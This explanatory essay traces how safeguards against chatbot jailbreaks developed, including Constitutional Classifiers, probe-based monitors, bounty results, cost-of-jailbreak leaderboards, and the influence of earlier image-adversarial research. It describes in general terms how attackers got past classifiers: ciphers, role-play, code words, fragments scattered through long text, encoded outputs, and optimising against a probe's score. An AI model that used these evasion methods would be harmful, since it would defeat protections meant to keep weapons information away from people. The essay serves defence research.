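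Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model of a process that has many steps. Their best tester had obtained detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and for twenty steps it is about 0.004%. They acknowledge that treating the steps as independent and equally hard is a simplification. A real attacker could look up some steps in a textbook or ask a different chatbot.

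Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote on his blog in February 2025 that he was disappointed by this goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. This is a fair complaint about the headline result but less fair to the research, because Sharma and colleagues did report how many questions each attempt got answered.

Designers who accept that the model will sometimes be fooled can put other barriers around it. Sharma and colleagues compare their system to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. The slices are the model's own refusal training, a classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the answer. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the company could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate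 them, close the accounts of people who keep trying, and update the classifiers when someone finds a weakness.

Monitoring is useful because finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts. If the company noticed only one failed attempt in a hundred, an attacker who needed 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.004% chance of going unnoticed. An attacker can improve those odds by spreading the attempts over many accounts, but no image defence could offer this kind of protection.

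The model underneath these safeguards can still produce harmful content, so they are not the wholesale alternative that Zou and colleagues wanted. Sharma and colleagues considered two methods that would come closer. Developers can try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, but this often fails to remove all of it. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but then they can't adapt the safeguard quickly when a new danger appears.

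### How the classifiers learn

A constitution, in Anthropic's use of the word, is a list of rules in plain language that describe which content is allowed and which isn't. One of the company's examples is that recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A version of the model without safety training wrote requests covering every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
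2. Software varied these texts by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often in combination.
3. The same kind of model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
4. The researchers added a large pool of harmless requests and answers, so that the classifiers would learn to leave ordinary users alone.

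They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the whole prompt once. The output classifier works while the model is writing, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token t for which

p(harmful | the first t tokens) > threshold

Users read an answer as it is generated, so the classifier has to decide early whether to stop it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict the label of the complete answer from every partial one. As training went on, they increasingly scored it on the highest probability of harm it had assigned so far in the answer, because in use a single high probability is enough to stop it.

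### Thousands of hours of attempts

The team first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. They estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a likely range from 3,242 to 7,417.

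Participants sent in 113 reports. None got all ten answers, and nine got more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report got more than five.

They then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rates are low even without protection because many participants had changed the questions to get them past the classifiers.

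The participants' best methods targeted the grader. They reworded questions to sound innocent, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to mention many of the items on the scoring list. Another report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a version that needed less computation and covered chemical weapons. On 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by software, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the share of refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

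Image researchers had learned that a fixed set of attacks is a weak test, and Anthropic followed its fixed set of prompts with a better one. For a week in February 2025, anyone could attack the system online. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that the company considered borderline universal. They used ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

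Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. A program told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have repaired them as soon as somebody broke through. Even so, volunteers found a universal jailbreak in less than a week, although an earlier version of the system had held up for two months.

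### Is this adversarial training?

The classifiers learn from attacks that a program has generated. This is closer to data augmentation, in which image researchers flip or crop the training pictures so that the network sees more variety, than to adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' sense. Their objective requires a fresh attack on the current weights at every step of training. Sharma and colleagues describe a model that writes attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and they don't mention selecting the ones that get past the classifier as it learns.

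Weaknesses found in testing do lead to retraining, but the process is slow and depends on people. Testers found weaknesses during development, and the team changed the constitution or the data and trained again. Redwood's researchers worked in similar rounds when they trained their injury classifier in 2022.

The method still did better than we might expect from training on known attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested the protected system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, and it refused over 95% of them. The classifiers also became more robust with larger models, more data and more ways of varying the texts. One reason may be that an attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer has to contain the information in a form he can use. A classifier that reads answers therefore has to handle a narrower range of texts than the model that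 reads requests.

The image research probably made Anthropic expect weaknesses in whatever it built, but the company tried this design because the usual method had failed. In its announcement, the company said that researchers had described these kinds of attack over ten years earlier and that, as far as it knew, no fully robust deep-learning model was in use. There were no chat models ten years before 2025, so the remark must refer to the older work on adversarial examples. But Sharma and colleagues give their own experience as the reason for trying classifiers. They had trained a model on successful attacks to stop the bad behaviour, and the improvement didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. By the time they tried classifiers, users had been jailbreaking chatbots for two years.

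### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the older system and found two weaknesses. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and having the model put them together. The attacker could also get past the output classifier by having the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

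Both tricks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on very hard science questions, but 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers found the gap between the two attacks' scores worrying, because it suggests somebody could find a third attack that reduces the model's capability less.

Safeguard designers responded with a single "exchange" classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more computing power, so they split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers the second check, which the user never notices.

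In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's hidden states by a weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations.

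The probe is difficult to train because each label describes a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences. If training punished the probe for calling those sentences harmless, it would learn to be suspicious of everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point:

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

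Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and positive scores mean harmful. Suppose a text has three tokens with scores of −3, −3 and 3. If its label is "harmful", the probe has classified the text correctly, since one high score is enough to stop an answer. A plain average of the errors gives a loss of about 2.05, mostly from the harmless beginning, but the weighted loss is only 0.06. If the label is "harmless", the high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with a plain average of 1.05. The weighting therefore reduces the loss for low scores before harmful content appears and increases it for false alarms.

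The table compares the four systems in Anthropic's own tests. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Compute, first system = 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
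| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust they tested, but one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is very little evidence. At the first system's rate, we would expect about 3.7, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs are better as a group is stronger. Together they had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The comparison is rough because the tests also differed in the model being protected, the questions and the prizes.

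The researchers also recorded how long the successful attacks took. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the first system, which by their own account took an average of 27 hours each. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found none. The table has no results from outside experts for that system.

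This system largely removes two of the three reasons Zou and colleagues gave for why nobody used image defences. Anthropic reports that it needs roughly 1% more computation, and it flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. The third reason, narrowness, still applies because the classifiers cover only the subjects in their constitution. But this limit is deliberate and applies only to topic. Attackers may phrase a request any way they like, whereas the image defences always assumed limits on the form of the attack.

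### When layers fail together

Stacking safeguards helps only if they fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who recommend it usually assume this without measuring it. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.6 they will miss 6.4%, so the second one adds much less than its designer might hope.

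Alotaibi and Ahmed measured whether seven safeguards on a small, older open model fail on the same harmful requests. They first ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model. Which requests got through had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs, because some requests are easier than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. The classifier provided most of the protection in the full stack. The stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately.

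Cunningham and colleagues measured how their layers overlap. On about 7,000 old jailbreak attempts, the mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. So different kinds of safeguard can complement each other, but designers have to check that they do.

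An image researcher would also distrust the probe, since Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in 2017 and a linear score is the easiest kind to manipulate. Anthropic writes that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output, but a probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test blocked no attacks because the attacker's search had moved its score into the harmless range. Their attacker could compute that score for every candidate prompt, whereas Anthropic's testers learned only whether the system had blocked them. The protection may therefore depend on keeping the probe secret, which goes against Kerckhoffs' principle.

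### More time to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it has a chance to notice when a riddle or story hides a request it should refuse. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI explored whether letting such a model reason for longer makes it more robust. Sharma and colleagues considered the approach promising but warned that it slows answers and could take a lot of computing power, depending on how much reasoning the model needs. They see it as a complement to classifiers.

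More reasoning should help most when an attack disguises a harmful request, but it can't do much when a harmful task is split into innocent questions. The closest method to extra reasoning in image research is randomized smoothing, which also uses more computation at run time to improve robustness. Carlini (2024) noted in *Making Adversarial ML Practical* that the largest models of the time used neither smoothing nor adversarial training against adversarial examples.

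### What a jailbreak cost in 2026

Most of these figures come from developers testing their own systems. In July 2026 FAR.AI published an independent comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers broke known jailbreak techniques into components and wrote software to recombine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each of four leading models, on requests about weapons, explosives and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They also estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same software to find a universal jailbreak.

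| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Jailbreaking Grok for hacking alone cost $24. Some parts of the attack came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI credits the two strong results to more than a year of steady work on layered defences, and says other developers could close the gap with methods already public.

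The test can expose a weak safeguard but can't show that one is strong. FAR.AI used known techniques, held some back, and left out the more resource-intensive attacks that adjust to the model's responses. By the standard Carlini and others set for image defences in 2019, the test lacks an adaptive attacker. FAR.AI calls its results a floor for the same reason.

F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, found a similar spread in August 2026 with its own index. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 for security, while Grok 4.5 had the lowest score on the list, 45.20. The older and less capable Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. Safeguards evidently don't improve automatically as models become more capable, which fits Wei and colleagues' 2023 argument that scale wouldn't solve the problem.

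An episode in June 2026 illustrates quick patching and why people disagree about it. According to F5, the US Commerce Department placed controls on an Anthropic model over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has similar ones. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. The model returned with a new classifier that looks for attempts to find software vulnerabilities or write exploits for them, and sends those prompts to an older model. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests but also catches some legitimate programming requests.

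The two sides disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. The Frontier Model Forum's framework for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks is meant to settle such questions. A jailbreak like this one would get a low score for breadth but could still get a high score for what it unlocks.

### Whether the lesson held

Xander Davies works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, he reported that his team had found a way past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested. The team reported attacks on GPT-5 to OpenAI and on Constitutional Classifiers to Anthropic, then worked with each company to fix them. Experts also broke the two-stage classifier system. These results fit the expectation, drawn from work on image classifiers, that skilled attackers always get through.

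But the summary of the same talk also describes attacks as significantly harder than before, thanks to dedicated engineering. By FAR.AI's estimates, $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, while more than 200 times that amount found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Image researchers had little reason to think about how much effort an attack took, because PGD takes seconds whether the defence is good or bad, and a defence either had a hole within the pixel limit or didn't. Effort matters a great deal for a hosted chat model, because an attacker who needs 100 hours and thousands of attempts will often give up or get caught, and the company can patch the hole once it learns of it. People who took the image record to mean that defence was hopeless therefore underestimated what money and engineering could achieve.

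The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Carlini's warning was about building a model that never fails, which nobody has done. Safeguards improved because designers accepted this and set a narrower goal for their defenses.

How much it helps to make jailbreaks harder to find depends on conditions that image researchers would not have let defenders assume under their threat model. If an expert publishes a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find, other people can use it without that effort until the company blocks it. An attacker who fails on one company's model can also move on to a less protected one. And because the classifiers run on the company's servers, anyone who downloads a model's released weights can run it without that protection.

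## What would have happened without the image research

How much of the response to jailbreaks we owe to image research depends on what people would have done since 2013 without it. We have evidence of what other fields had produced by the end of 2022 and of who did the work on jailbreaks afterwards, but any claim about what would have happened without the image research, or how soon, is conjecture.

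### Other ancestors

Developers would have faced jailbreaks even without the image research, since ChatGPT's first users wrote them in ordinary sentences. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, describe how one family of these prompts, called DAN for "Do Anything Now", spread on forums such as Reddit.

Attacks on machine learning are also older than the image work. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. Galinkin and Sablotny date the field to at least 2008, when attackers used machine learning to optimise the text of a message against a spam filter. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on malware detectors came out of this security research and already used gradients. So the main idea of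 the image attacks had a second origin in computer security.

Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule behind adaptive attacks, is much older than the image research. Nasr and colleagues trace it to 1883. Security researchers would surely have applied it to chat models, but it's less clear that people who design defences would have followed it. Galinkin and Sablotny's detector gives some reason for doubt.

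The two researchers, who work at NVIDIA, describe jailbreak detection as developing the way other security defences did, from matching known strings to trained classifiers. Their detector turns a whole prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then classifies the list. On prompts collected from Reddit, Discord and similar places, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of other prompts. But part of its training data came from the same group of collectors, and it missed 81% of jailbreaks on another public set. They mention a 2022 review which found that attacks adapted to each defence it covered had beaten all of them, but they did not test their detector against such attacks and used only existing prompts in their comparisons.

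Work on reading comprehension was also a precursor to jailbreaks, but it was less independent of the image research. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the passages that question-answering programs had to read. The right answer stayed the same, but the average score of sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%. The attack needed no gradients and could use ordinary English, so it was closer to a jailbreak than most image attacks were. But Jia and Liang built on the image papers and took the term "adversarial examples" from them.

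Red-teaming is the research most closely related to jailbreaking, and its two best-known early papers on language models appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. In one version, they trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, much as Nasr and colleagues did in one of their attacks three years later. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had people attack the company's models and published almost 39,000 of the attempts. Gwern's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, a long reading list, also includes papers from 2020 and 2021 on making open-ended chatbots safe.

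### The people who moved

Image research also supplied people, and it's fairly easy to trace where they went.

Carlini had spent years breaking image defences when he co-wrote the June 2023 test of aligned models and the GCG paper. In March 2025 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic, at first for one year (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*). He wanted to influence the design of leading models before companies released them. Florian Tramèr, now at ETH Zürich, studied how attacks transfer between image classifiers in 2017 and co-wrote the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. He then worked on the June 2023 test and the 2025 test of 12 defences.

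OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August 2024 that Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had moved from image certificates to GCG, had joined its board. The announcement listed the robustness of classifiers among the main subjects of his work. In September 2024, the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with Kolter as chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). He was still chair when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The committee oversees safety practices across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Aleksander Mądry, who led the work on PGD, later headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses models for dangerous capabilities.

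Less famous researchers followed the same route. Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion helped build RobustBench in 2020, and in 2024 they broke R2D2 with simple adaptive attacks. Edoardo Debenedetti, another of RobustBench's creators, led the 2025 work that protects AI agents by limiting their permissions, with Carlini and Tramèr as co-authors. That work is good evidence that people who knew the history of image research were willing to stop relying on a robust model.

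These appointments show that companies valued a background in image robustness, but not that this background changed any decision or that a security expert without it would have decided differently.

### What they knew that others didn't

In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini said he had mostly advised Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and their students on GCG. He divides this kind of attack into an objective, the number the attacker wants to raise or lower, and an optimiser, the method of changing it.

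He recalled first seeing GCG's objective, making the model begin by agreeing, in a paper by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Jailbroken*. Zou and colleagues credited it to people who wrote jailbreaks by hand. On either account, the objective came from people who studied language models. The optimiser was similar to the 2020 prompt-search tool, and Carlini says the team also used much more compute than earlier researchers had.

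Experience with image research probably made Carlini and colleagues more persistent. When the attacks of June 2023 failed against Vicuna, they suspected that their search method was at fault. Someone who had never seen image defences broken one after another might have taken the failures as proof that Vicuna was robust. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits what they did next.

Another exchange in the interview is better evidence. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked about a study in which a defender kept retraining a detector that monitored a model's internal states, and an attacker got past each new version for 70 rounds. Labenz still wasn't sure what to make of it. Carlini had expected the result, because Tramèr and Nicolas Papernot had asked almost the same question about image classifiers in 2016 or 2017, when they studied what happens if a defender blocks the best direction of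 attack. The image research prepared him in a practical way, by helping him predict how a new defence would fail.

He also helped students attack models designed to prevent retraining for harmful purposes. He said that work drew on lessons from the previous five to ten years, but that many of the techniques were very different.

In about 2024, Carlini thought that the papers he had co-written had probably broken more image defences than all other papers combined. He explained that he enjoys this work and does it before others get to it, "and so other people just don't do it as much". If he's right, others would have done some of the same work without him, though probably later and less well.

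### How long a delay?

The middle column of this table lists evidence. The right-hand column is conjecture.

| Part of the response | What existed outside image research | Likely effect of having no image research |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by hand | ChatGPT's users, from December 2022 | None |
| Collecting attacks and retraining | Red-teaming at Anthropic, 2022 | Almost none |
| Automated attacks in plain language | Perez and colleagues, 2022 | A delay of some months |
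| Gradient search for suffixes | Biggio and colleagues' attack on malware detectors, 2013 | A delay of perhaps a year or more |
| Adaptive testing of defences | Kerckhoffs' rule, 1883 | Fewer people able to do it, and false claims that last longer |

The third row is the least certain. PAIR, the rewording attack, appeared in October 2023, about three months after GCG, but it wasn't clearly independent of the image research. Eric Wong and Alexander Robey co-wrote it, and Wong had worked with Kolter on image certificates. Perez and colleagues' program is better evidence that such an attack would have been discovered anyway, because it already had a language model searching for ways to make a chatbot misbehave. Using it to get past refusals would have been an obvious next step once millions of people were trying to do the same.

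The gradient row depends on work on prompts as well as attacks. People would have wanted a tool like AutoPrompt anyway, but AutoPrompt grew out of an attack based on an idea from image research. Without that research, some of the delay would have started before 2020.

### The charge that it misled the field

Image research might also have done harm. Nasr and colleagues argue that some researchers hoped to repeat PGD's success because they approached language-model testing "as if it were a (vision) adversarial example problem". Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defences is more like computer security, where software rarely finds the important attacks by itself except in simple search problems such as guessing passwords.

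That hope was so strong that, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, Carlini told Cognitive Revolution he didn't know how to think about people successfully jailbreaking models by typing at a keyboard. As a security researcher he found it normal, since people find bugs by playing with a program. As a machine-learning researcher he found it bizarre, because the model is a mathematical object and an attack that uses the mathematics ought to be stronger. He compared it to breaking a database by politely asking it to delete a table.

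However, it's hard to say how much of this attitude came from the image research, because anyone trained in machine learning might share it. Nasr and colleagues' ten examples of attempts to copy the image attacks include PAIR and a program by Perez and colleagues, neither of which uses gradients from the target model. Those two attacks resemble PGD only in being automatic, and researchers had good reasons unrelated to images for wanting automatic tests. For example, a company can't hire people to test every new version of a model against every kind of request.

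There is clearer evidence for a narrower criticism, that image research gave attacks on language models a goal some attackers didn't need. Galinkin and Sablotny, citing work from 2022, note that early attacks followed the image trend and aimed to be imperceptible. Imperceptibility doesn't help people who jailbreak a chatbot for themselves.

GCG is the best reply to the charge that image research sent people toward the wrong method. It was probably the first automated attack to get past the refusals of several companies' models, though its success rates were uneven. It came from an attempt to do to text what PGD had done to images, and it showed in July 2023 that programs, as well as clever users, could get past refusals. Developers learned this when chat products were less than a year old. Even if the charge is right, plain-language attacks arrived so soon afterwards that the image work can't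 have delayed the discovery of attacks for long.

The damage to testing probably lasted longer. Designers who ran GCG with a small budget and published a success rate near zero had a respectable-looking reason to believe in their defence. Without a gradient attack to run, some of them would have asked people to try to break the defence, and others would have tested only on old prompts, as many did anyway.

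### What the programme cost

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini counted over nine thousand papers on the subject. If the average paper took one researcher six months, that is about 4,500 years of skilled work, though not all of it was on images.

Carlini had expressed doubts before the talk, in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022). He gave three possible reasons for the research: general robustness, worst-case robustness, and robustness against practical attacks. He asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. He also compared the field unfavourably with cryptography, which took less than six years to reach AES, an encryption standard he called basically perfect, whereas undergraduates were still breaking new image defences after more than six years of work.

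The argument for the image research is that it studied worst-case failure in the simplest setting available, where a five-year-old can give the right answer. If nobody can make an image classifier reliable, making a chat model reliable is unlikely to be easier. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't justify the nine thousand papers written on it.

Defence research had limited success even for image classifiers. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter* summarises a test of classifiers on eighteen new kinds of attack, in which existing defence techniques gave only small improvements. The most robust model, at 27.7% accuracy, had learned from a large and varied collection of pictures, with no adversarial training. In his 2022 slides, Carlini likewise compared six years of specially trained networks with a single diffusion model, a type of image generator, and said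 certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that surprised him most. General progress in machine learning seems to have produced some of the robustness that specialists were trying to achieve.

The field gained more from the work on testing defences. In his slides, Carlini names this as the clear gain, because people who try hard now know how to evaluate a defence correctly. But nearly all of that knowledge had been published by 2020, including PGD, the paper on obfuscated gradients, the testing guidelines and AutoAttack. Carlini's list of papers grew from over 1,000 in 2019 to more than 13,000 in 2025, so most of the papers came after most of the lessons. Working on some of the later papers trained people who went on to study jailbreaks, and a few of those papers improved the attacks. If the field had moved to practical systems in 2020, it would probably still have had nearly everything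 that later proved useful, and some of those researchers might have been studying chatbots before the public started breaking them.
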